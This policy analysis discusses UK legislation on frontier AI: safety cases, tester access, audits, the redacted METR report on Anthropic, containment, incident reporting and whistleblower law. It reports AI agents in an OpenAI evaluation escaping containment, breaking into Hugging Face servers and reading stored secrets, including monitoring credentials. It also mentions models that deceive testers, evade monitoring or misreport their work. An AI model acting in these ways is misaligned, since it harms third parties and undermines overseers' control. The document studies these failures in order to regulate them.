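Governments have regulated other dangerous industries without waiting for precise figures. Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to produce a safety case since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. In it, the operator has to identify what could go wrong and justify its precautions, and gaps in its knowledge count against it. The operator, which knows the installation best, therefore has a reason to pay for better measurement.

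Engineers have decades of failure records for valves and pipes, whereas a new AI model can have abilities that its predecessors lacked. OpenAI cites this "emergent complexity" as the reason safety cases for AI cannot yet match those for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case can also be a mere formality. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer under pressure to launch could easily make the same mistake, so the value of a safety case depends on who checks it.

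Even so, OpenAI published its guidelines on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1. In them, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It has since proposed that developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle the exact threshold or how to pass the first check. OpenAI also argues that a company which holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the same problem in September, when it suggested asking companies what stops competition from becoming "a race to the bottom in safety". A rough threshold that binds every developer would reduce the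 pressure to cut safety to keep up, even if its exact position were debatable.

The uncertainty is a stronger argument against numerical limits on probability than against a law. Regulations could start with biological and cyber capabilities, which developers already test. For deception and loss of control, a Bill could begin by requiring developers to justify releasing a model that did worse than the one before, a relative rule similar to the comparison OpenAI reported for GPT-6.1. This rule would not need an absolute measure of danger, but it would work badly if the earlier model was unsafe, and it would give companies a reason to choose easy tests. Regulators would therefore have to control the tests and replace the rule once better measures existed.

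### How to tell whether the gaps had closed

Gap I would be closed when an outsider could use the published rules and a model's test results to work out whether the developer may release it. The government could check this by giving the same test results to two independent teams of assessors. If the teams often disagreed, the threshold would be too vague. Each year, the government could also compare the list of covered models with AISI's capability measurements. If a model outside the law was as capable as those on the list, the scope rule would be out of date.

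For gap V, the simplest check is whether every covered release in Britain has a safety case dated before the release. That would show compliance, but companies could comply with poor documents. A better measure would be to compare incidents after release with the safety cases and count how often the developer had ruled out a failure that then happened. The number of cases that assessors sent back would also help, although a year with none could mean that developers had prepared well or that nobody had read the cases closely.

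## Access to models and independent checks of safety claims

A safety claim is hard to trust unless someone outside the company can examine the model and the records behind it, and can report the result without the company's permission. British law does not guarantee outsiders either this access or the freedom to report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as gap II and the lack of independent verification as gap III, and it wants the government to close both. Its summary does not say how much access is needed or who should verify the claims, so a Bill would have to specify both.

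Lack of access and lack of independence are separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the other. An academic who tests a public chatbot is independent but sees only what customers see, while a consultant paid by the developer may see everything but have reasons not to disclose it.

### How AISI gets access now

AISI's voluntary arrangement with developers dates from the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the developers agreed to submit new models for testing.

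Before the general election of July 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name any company that refused and to publish the company's reasons, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. Computer Weekly traced the committee's concern to reports by the news outlet Politico, so the evidence was second-hand. A year later, an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Clark, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach cannot give anyone access to a model before release, because nobody outside the company is using it yet.

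The clearest refusals came in September 2026. On 9 September, the press reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

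By 25 September, the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

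Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access after all, following talks with the US. He was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. On 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs in a written answer, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that AISI still tests the world's most capable models before deployment.

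A statutory power would help most when a developer refuses access to a model for its own reasons, because a regulator could fine the company or keep the model off the British market. It would help less if the US government objected, because a US company could obey its own government and sell the model everywhere except Britain. Even so, a legal duty to the UK would have given a company a stronger reason to turn down the White House's request in September. Britain would probably need both an Act and an agreement with Washington.

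If a Bill gave only a right of access to models, a developer could comply by sending the model the night before launch, or by sending an early version and releasing a later one. To prevent this, the Bill could require a minimum testing period, confirmation that the tested version is the one being released, and notice of any later change big enough to need new tests.

### AISI's capacity

AISI already covers a wide range of risks. Its testers measure cyber capabilities and alignment, and have caught AI agents taking actions that nobody asked for, according to Stan. AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. That ranking does not show whether AISI could cope if the law required it to test every covered model.

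A recent outside assessment gives a rough idea of the labour involved. METR, the independent evaluator, spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic this autumn with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 person-weeks. Two such assessments a year at each of the four companies that testified in October would take about 220 person-weeks, or five people working full time. But METR studied only the pace of Anthropic's progress and AI's part in it. Adding biology, cyber-attacks, deception and safeguards could take several times as much work. AISI would also have to compete for specialists with the companies it examined.

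### Five levels of access

A statutory right to "access" could mean anything from an ordinary customer account to on-site work at the developer's office. Giving testers more access would also increase the damage a leak could do.

| What the tester gets | What it can reveal | Main security or confidentiality cost |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Whether safeguards withstand attack, and how the model treats ordinary users | Very low after release; before release, a leak could reveal the company's plans |
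| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for a criminal who got round its protections | Testers hold a dangerous tool and need vetting and secure systems |
| The weights (trained parameters) | Abilities that appear after further training, and internal signs that a model recognises a test | Thieves who copied the weights would have the whole model |
| Internal documents | Unpublished test results, incidents and doubts about the public safety claims | Rivals could learn valuable research methods |
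| Staff interviews | How the company reached a decision, and concerns that nobody wrote down | Staff may reveal trade secrets or fear for their jobs |

The difference between the first two levels matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. If a public chatbot refuses to help with a biological weapon, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to help or its safeguards blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards shows which is true, and how much help the model could give if the safeguards failed. A tester with both versions can also measure how well the safeguards work.

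Developers can give testers access to a model's weights without giving them a copy, by letting them run their own experiments on the developer's computers. This keeps the weights in one place, although the developer can then watch what the testers do. Access to weights could be worth the extra risk for a model that might behave differently when tested, because testers who see only the model's answers have to infer what produced them.

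Anthropic's August risk report had a public and a private version, and no test of a model would have uncovered the difference between them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate on the central estimate, but it hid how close the company thought it was to a factor of two.

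METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also assessed the company's conclusions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reviewers can also catch weak reasoning without testing a model. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Two months earlier, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. A verifier is more credible when it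 sometimes endorses a company's work and sometimes rejects it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work. It is funded by donations but accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

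METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

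The figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, other causes would explain about 0.2 of the 0.9 increase, so without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI's share matters for policy because better AI could speed up the next round of research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating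 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Readers cannot fully check METR's findings because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public knows roughly what is missing but has to trust METR's reading of it. Even full disclosure might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

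### The committee's dispute with Anthropic

Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on 27 November. He asked for the complete report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Replying to Byrne on 4 December, White refused to provide the report and gave one commercial reason for all the redactions instead of explaining each one. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and described them as serious.

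Later the same day, Byrne narrowed the request, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that MPs need the evidence to judge the risks to the country. The request was still open on 5 December.

Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR, so it must trust some outsiders with confidential material. Sharing it with a select committee would be riskier. Anthropic has an agreement with METR about what METR may publish, but a committee decides for itself what to publish, and parliamentary privilege protects it from being sued over that decision. MPs also have less technical expertise than METR and might need help to interpret the evidence.

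Anthropic could meet part of the request without handing over a copy. MPs and a specialist adviser could read the report in a secure room, or AISI could read it and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. Either option would let someone outside the company and its chosen evaluator check the work, with much less risk of exposing the research methods.

### Can the committee compel it?

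Both of Byrne's letters were requests, but the committee could formally order Anthropic to produce the document under Standing Order No. 152. If Anthropic refused, the committee could report the refusal to the House of Commons, which could declare it a contempt of Parliament.

The penalties are weak in practice. The Commons last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, so the likely result would be a public reprimand. Its powers also apply only within the UK. It may be able to enforce an order against White, who runs Anthropic's British office, but the company is American, and the Commons cannot enforce an order against executives or documents in San Francisco.

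Parliament has obtained a technology company's secrets this way before. In November 2018, the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee used its powers to obtain internal Facebook documents from the founder of Six4Three, an American software company that was suing Facebook. A Californian court had sealed the documents, but the founder had them with him on a visit to London. The committee published a selection the following month. The case shows that the power can work on someone who is physically in Britain. It also gives Anthropic a reason to doubt that documents sent to a committee will stay private.

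A Bill could give a regulator a more reliable power to demand information from AI companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already has such a power over online platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023 and can fine those that refuse. An equivalent power for frontier AI could apply to any company that offers a covered model in Britain, and the law could require officials to keep trade secrets confidential. Parliament could then question the regulator about its findings without having to hold the documents itself.

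### Who should do the checking

A state body such as AISI has no customers to please, and its staff can use secret intelligence about how criminals and hostile states operate. It can also be made answerable to Parliament. But AISI is part of a government that wants AI investment and depends on good relations with Washington. A minister who had just sought investment from a company might not welcome a damning test result. The law could reduce political pressure on AISI by letting its testers publish their findings without ministerial approval.

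In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to have annual audits by independent private auditors, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Britain could license private auditors to ensure that they were competent, and they could share the workload with a state body. The Illinois audits have not begun, so nobody can yet judge their quality.

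Annual audits also fit poorly with the pace of releases, since a company could release and withdraw several models between audits. They are better suited to checking a company's procedures, such as whether it follows its own testing policy, than to approving each model.

The other weakness is that developers who choose and pay their auditors can replace a strict one with a more lenient one, as banks could with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In finance, Britain already limits this through section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, under which regulators can require a firm to pay for a report by an outside expert and can appoint the expert themselves. A Bill could copy that rule, so that developers paid for the audit but did not choose the auditor.

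Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for long periods under a contract. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

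People who stay in a company for months can learn things that a visiting auditor would miss, including which documents to ask for, but they may also grow sympathetic to the colleagues they see every day. The comparison with bank examiners leaves out the examiners' legal powers. A bank cannot end its supervision by declining to renew a contract, but an AI developer can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The evaluator may therefore soften its criticism, even if the developer never asks it to.

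METR's embedded evaluators learned things about Anthropic that AISI could not have learned from testing a model. METR was candid about the redactions in its report, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence the public saw. A Bill could keep embedded evaluators but require them to send their full report to the regulator. The developer would propose redactions to the public version, and the regulator would decide which to accept. Anthropic could have protected the same research methods under that system, but an official would have read the unredacted report.

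Under this system, AISI or another public body would need enough experts to understand the reports and read them critically.

### Testing the testers

The government could check whether gap II had closed by publishing a record of every covered release. The record would show when AISI requested and received the model, which version it got and how many days it had before launch. If AISI missed a release, or repeatedly received models too late to finish its tests, the Act's access power would be failing. The record should also include models that companies launched elsewhere but withheld from Britain, because full access to the models released in Britain would mean little if developers were avoiding the country.

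Gap III is harder to measure because a clean report could mean that the model is safe or that the auditor was careless. A regulator could test auditors by commissioning a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to misreport its work when the context suggests that nobody will check, and seeing which auditors found it. Auditors that repeatedly missed such flaws would lose their licences. The regulator could also ask a second team to repeat a sample of assessments using the original evidence, and publish how often the two teams disagreed.

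## Controls on unreleased systems, incident reports and whistleblowers

Testers and auditors can examine only what they know about, and much of what goes wrong with frontier AI happens inside a company before outsiders know the model exists. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient controls on training, containment and internal deployment (a developer's own use of a model, often before release) as gap IV, the lack of mandatory incident reporting as gap VI, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers as gap X.

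The committee recommends that the government close all three. Its heading for gap IV includes the words "enforceable containment", which implies a legal standard with penalties rather than each company's own rules. The committee's summary doesn't set a deadline for reporting incidents or say who employees should be able to take concerns to, so a Bill would have to specify both.

### The Hugging Face break-in, from first warning to public account

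In July 2026, AI agents running inside an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had warnings weeks earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in late May an internal team saw models under test reach the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

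The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, take full control of at least one and download four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees did not know about the attack for several days.

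| Date in 2026 | Event | Did OpenAI have a legal duty to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models reach the internet | Not in Britain, and probably not in California |
| 27 June | A tool raises an alert and the evaluation continues | Not in Britain, and probably not in California |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face reports a security incident | Probably to the EU, but not to California or Britain |
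| 21 July | OpenAI says its unreleased models caused the incident | No AI safety law required a public statement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | No AI safety law required publication |
| 30 September | OpenAI says it has sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations | No AI safety law set a date for the notices |

OpenAI made its first public statement more than seven weeks after the first sighting, based on the date given in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

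The 100 notices show that Hugging Face was not the only case. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI sent them where its models had got past another organisation's security controls, may have disrupted an online service or had otherwise harmed a website. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

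### Why rules that begin at release miss this

Product safety law usually applies once a product goes on sale, because the people it might hurt are customers. But an AI agent with internet access can hurt a stranger while its developer is still testing it. A law that applied only after release would also never cover a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article from a Chinese legal publication, argues that this leaves it unclear whether the Act's duties on testing, security and incident reporting apply to a model still in the laboratory. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A reporting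 duty that depends on which model was running would be a poor one for the UK to copy.

Laws in Illinois and California partly cover unreleased systems. Huxiu notes that the Illinois law lists development as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in both states still arise at deployment. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Similar summaries would give British officials information they now lack, but the developer both writes and interprets the assessment.

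### Writing a containment duty

A Bill could apply to any company that trains, tests or uses a covered model, whether or not it plans a release. It could set a general duty to keep agents out of systems they have no permission to enter, and leave the technical measures to a code of practice, as with the methods for testing models.

The events of May and June suggest what the code might contain:

- Before an evaluation starts, someone outside the team running it checks that the agents cannot get out.
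- The monitoring tools sit on systems that the agents cannot reach.
- After any escape, a named senior person decides whether the evaluation continues, and records the reasons.
- The company keeps the logs, so that investigators can later work out what happened.

The third measure might have mattered most. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but the decision to continue fell to whoever was on call.

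Penalising developers every time a model escapes during an evaluation would be a mistake. Developers run evaluations to find out what a model can do, and if they were fined for each surprise, they would run fewer tests or make them less realistic. Penalties would do more good if they applied to companies that ignored an alert, skipped the checks or destroyed the logs. Whether an official should also be able to order a training run to stop is a separate question.

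Parliament could directly regulate what Google DeepMind does at its London headquarters. For evaluations abroad, it could make adequate containment a condition of selling a covered model in Britain. That condition would apply to OpenAI, but not to a company that used its best model only internally and sold nothing in Britain. If the rules were strict for work done in Britain but weak for work done abroad, DeepMind would also have a reason to move its riskiest evaluations overseas.

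Inspectors could run unannounced drills to test whether gap IV had closed. They would set off a realistic alert and time how long it took to reach someone with authority to stop the evaluation. They could also count how often the developer, rather than a victim, discovered an escape.

### Who had to be told in July

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold.

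The law's wording makes that unsurprising. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Stolen code and compromised servers are serious for the company that owns them, but fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Its author, Scott Wiener, now says that signing the narrower one was a mistake. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. The break-in fits that description much better, although OpenAI could have disputed whether it raised the risk of critical harm.

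California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead got information by opening an investigation in September and then serving OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. Investigators can learn more from a subpoena than from a report, but they have to know about the incident first.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows fifteen days, but the shorter deadline would not have helped in this case. New York's definition of a reportable incident largely follows California's, so a developer could still have concluded that the incident was not reportable.

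| Law | Deadline | What triggers a report | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Below the threshold, officials said |
| New York: RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Largely the same as in California | Not yet in force |
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | Without undue delay; under the code, five days for a serious cyber breach | A "serious incident" | OpenAI notified the authorities |
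| UK: data protection law | 72 hours | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | Any duty would have fallen on Hugging Face |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 24 hours, then a full report by 72 hours | A significant incident at a regulated service | Not yet law |

OpenAI notified the EU of an earlier incident, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It filed no formal report on a later incident known as "RubyGems", a European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Commission's AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the EU's AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, which gives companies some room not to report.

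In Britain, OpenAI had no duty as an AI developer to report the incident, though it could have told AISI voluntarily. Chi Onwurah MP wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. Ten weeks later, the committee said that there was no mandatory incident reporting.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change

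Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons in November 2025, and MPs approved its principles at second reading in January 2026. It had not become law by 14 October, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it would assess the Bill's proposed protections against the evidence it heard on safety testing and incident reporting.

The Bill would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services and some digital companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These companies would also have to send the 24-hour notice and report some incidents that were likely to cause serious disruption but had not yet done so.

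If Hugging Face counted as a regulated cloud service in Britain, the Bill would require it to report a break-in like July's, in which intruders took over its servers, but OpenAI would not have to report that its agents were the intruders. The late May escape would also fall outside the Bill, because it disrupted no essential service.

A separate duty on AI developers would be better than extending the Bill to cover them. The Bill would let ministers add sectors by regulations, which might be quicker, but its rules are designed to protect essential services and are poorly suited to risks such as a model deceiving its testers or helping somebody design a pathogen.

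### Drafting a duty to report

#### What counts, and when the clock starts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition includes both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

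If the 27 June alert had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, days before the disclosure and perhaps after the agents had got in. If the late May sighting had been reportable, even the 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June.

An early report would have helped only if somebody had read it, understood it and pressed OpenAI to act. OpenAI's staff had the same information and let the evaluation run.

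The opposite danger is a flood of trivial reports. If four developers each reported ten minor escapes a week, officials would receive about 2,000 reports a year. British workplace law deals with this by listing the near misses that employers must report. Under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, an employer must report the collapse of a crane even if it hits nobody, but need not report every dropped spanner. An equivalent list for AI could include an agent's unauthorised access to the internet or another organisation's systems, tampering with monitoring tools, and unauthorised copying of a model. The committee put a similar list to the companies in September. Developers could report lesser events in a quarterly return.

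When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry delays the deadline. A British rule could start the period when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a listed event. The first report would then be short and sometimes wrong. OpenAI took five weeks from its first public statement to its technical report, so a Bill would also need a later deadline for the full account.

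#### Who receives reports, and what they publish

AISI has the expertise to understand a report, though a reporting role could strain its voluntary relationship with developers. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security authority, handles hacking well but has less reason to know about deceptive models. With a single reporting address that sent reports to both, a company would not have to choose between them during an emergency. The developer should also tell the victim directly and quickly. The public learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face only when OpenAI announced it, about a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

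Companies already share some of this information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) stresses getting timely warnings to the people who can act on them. An agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement is used unclear. Private sharing can spread a fix quickly, but it gives ministers no record of how often things go wrong.

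Publishing every incident report immediately could expose unfixed weaknesses and would make companies cautious about what they wrote. California's SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public records law and provides for anonymised annual summaries. Britain could publish more, including a short notice of each serious incident once the victim is safe and a full account after an investigation.

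GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, which the EU's rules do not require. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is a good model, because it investigates causes and leaves blame to the courts. GovAI also suggests a trial of "safe harbours", which would spare companies some penalties if they reported incidents early and candidly. This protection should not extend to claims by victims, because a developer could then reduce the compensation it owed them by reporting the incident.

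Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted a stronger SB 53 after the break-in. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Ziosi also treats how reports are sorted as an early choice with lasting effects.

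#### Detecting too few reports, or too many

Officials could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing developers' reports with incidents that victims, journalists and AISI had found independently. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers have then reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported half of all incidents, the total would be about 80 (40 × 20 ÷ 10). The true total would probably be higher, because obvious incidents tend to appear on both lists. RubyGems would have counted as unreported, because the AI Office knew about it without a formal report.

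If the rules required too much reporting, unread reports would pile up and officials would close a growing share without acting. Shortening the list of reportable near misses would fix this. Officials would have good reason to visit a large developer that reported nothing for a year.

### Whistleblowers under British law

Reporting duties rely on the company to describe its own failures. The former OpenAI staff told MPs in October that an employee may be the only other person who knows about those failures.

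The main protections for whistleblowers come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added them to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They cover employees, agency workers and some contractors from their first day. If an employer sacks or punishes a worker for a protected disclosure, an employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation. The law generally excludes volunteers and the genuinely self-employed, so an independent researcher with access to a model may have no protection.

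To qualify, workers must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or the concealment of any of these. The wrongdoing can have happened abroad and under foreign law, so someone in London could report a breach of SB 53 in California.

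This list fits frontier AI badly. A developer that releases a model after weak testing may not have broken any British law, because no law requires the testing. A worker could instead report a danger to health or safety, but the danger must already exist or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A worker who put the chance of a disaster at 5% could argue that a 5% chance of many deaths is itself a danger, but would have to risk their job to find out whether a tribunal agreed.

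A Bill could fix much of this without mentioning whistleblowers. If developers had legal duties to test models, contain them and report incidents, a worker who revealed a breach would be disclosing a failure to meet a legal obligation, which the 1996 Act already covers. Parliament could add another category to the Act for serious risks that involve no breach.

### What a worker in a London office could disclose today

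Suppose an engineer in OpenAI's London office had learned on 27 June that agents had escaped and that the evaluation was continuing. British employment law would normally apply because the engineer works in Britain, even though the parent company is American, but the engineer's protection would depend on who they told.

| Recipient | Extra conditions | How safe it would have been |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or an official company channel | None | The safest route to action, though the company already knew |
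| A lawyer, for advice | None | Safe |
| A regulator on the government's list of "prescribed persons" | The worker reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and within the regulator's remit | Good for a leak of personal data, doubtful for loss of control |
| A journalist or outside evaluator | Stricter tests, usually including an earlier internal report or a reasonable fear of reprisal or a cover-up | Risky |
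| A select committee, as a witness | The committee accepts the evidence | Strong protection for the evidence itself |

Even the first route depends on the information showing a listed kind of wrongdoing, and on 27 June it was not obvious that it did. British hacking offences depend on what a person knew and intended, and when agents act without instructions, it is unclear who that person would be.

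The prescribed persons list is based on the remits of existing regulators, none of which is dedicated to frontier AI safety. MPs are on it, but only for matters within those remits. Ministers could add AISI by order, without waiting for a Bill, but that could make developers warier of AISI's testers. A new regulator would avoid this problem but take longer to set up.

The Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 gives select committee witnesses separate protection by making it an offence to punish someone for giving evidence to a committee of either House. An informal message to an MP may not count as evidence, so a worker would be wise to contact the committee's staff first.

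Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer, including a non-disclosure agreement, is void if it would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. The duty of confidence still applies to other disclosures, and a worker who misjudges whether a disclosure qualifies can face both dismissal and a claim for breach of contract.

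AI companies often pay staff partly in the parent company's shares, under an agreement governed by American law. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned exit terms under which leavers could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Section 43J refers to agreements with the employer, which for a London worker may be a British subsidiary, so it is uncertain whether it would void a gagging term in the parent's share plan. A Bill could remove this uncertainty by covering agreements with any company in the same group.

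A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how the law might work in practice. Duball reports that the company fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

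In Britain, the legal protection for a worker who makes a disclosure to an evaluator would depend on the employer's procedures. If they authorise the disclosure, the law treats it as if the worker had told the employer. Otherwise, the evaluator is in roughly the same position as a journalist, and the worker has to pass stricter tests. A Bill could make licensed evaluators protected recipients for any model they are assessing, since they need candid answers from staff and already have duties to keep secrets.

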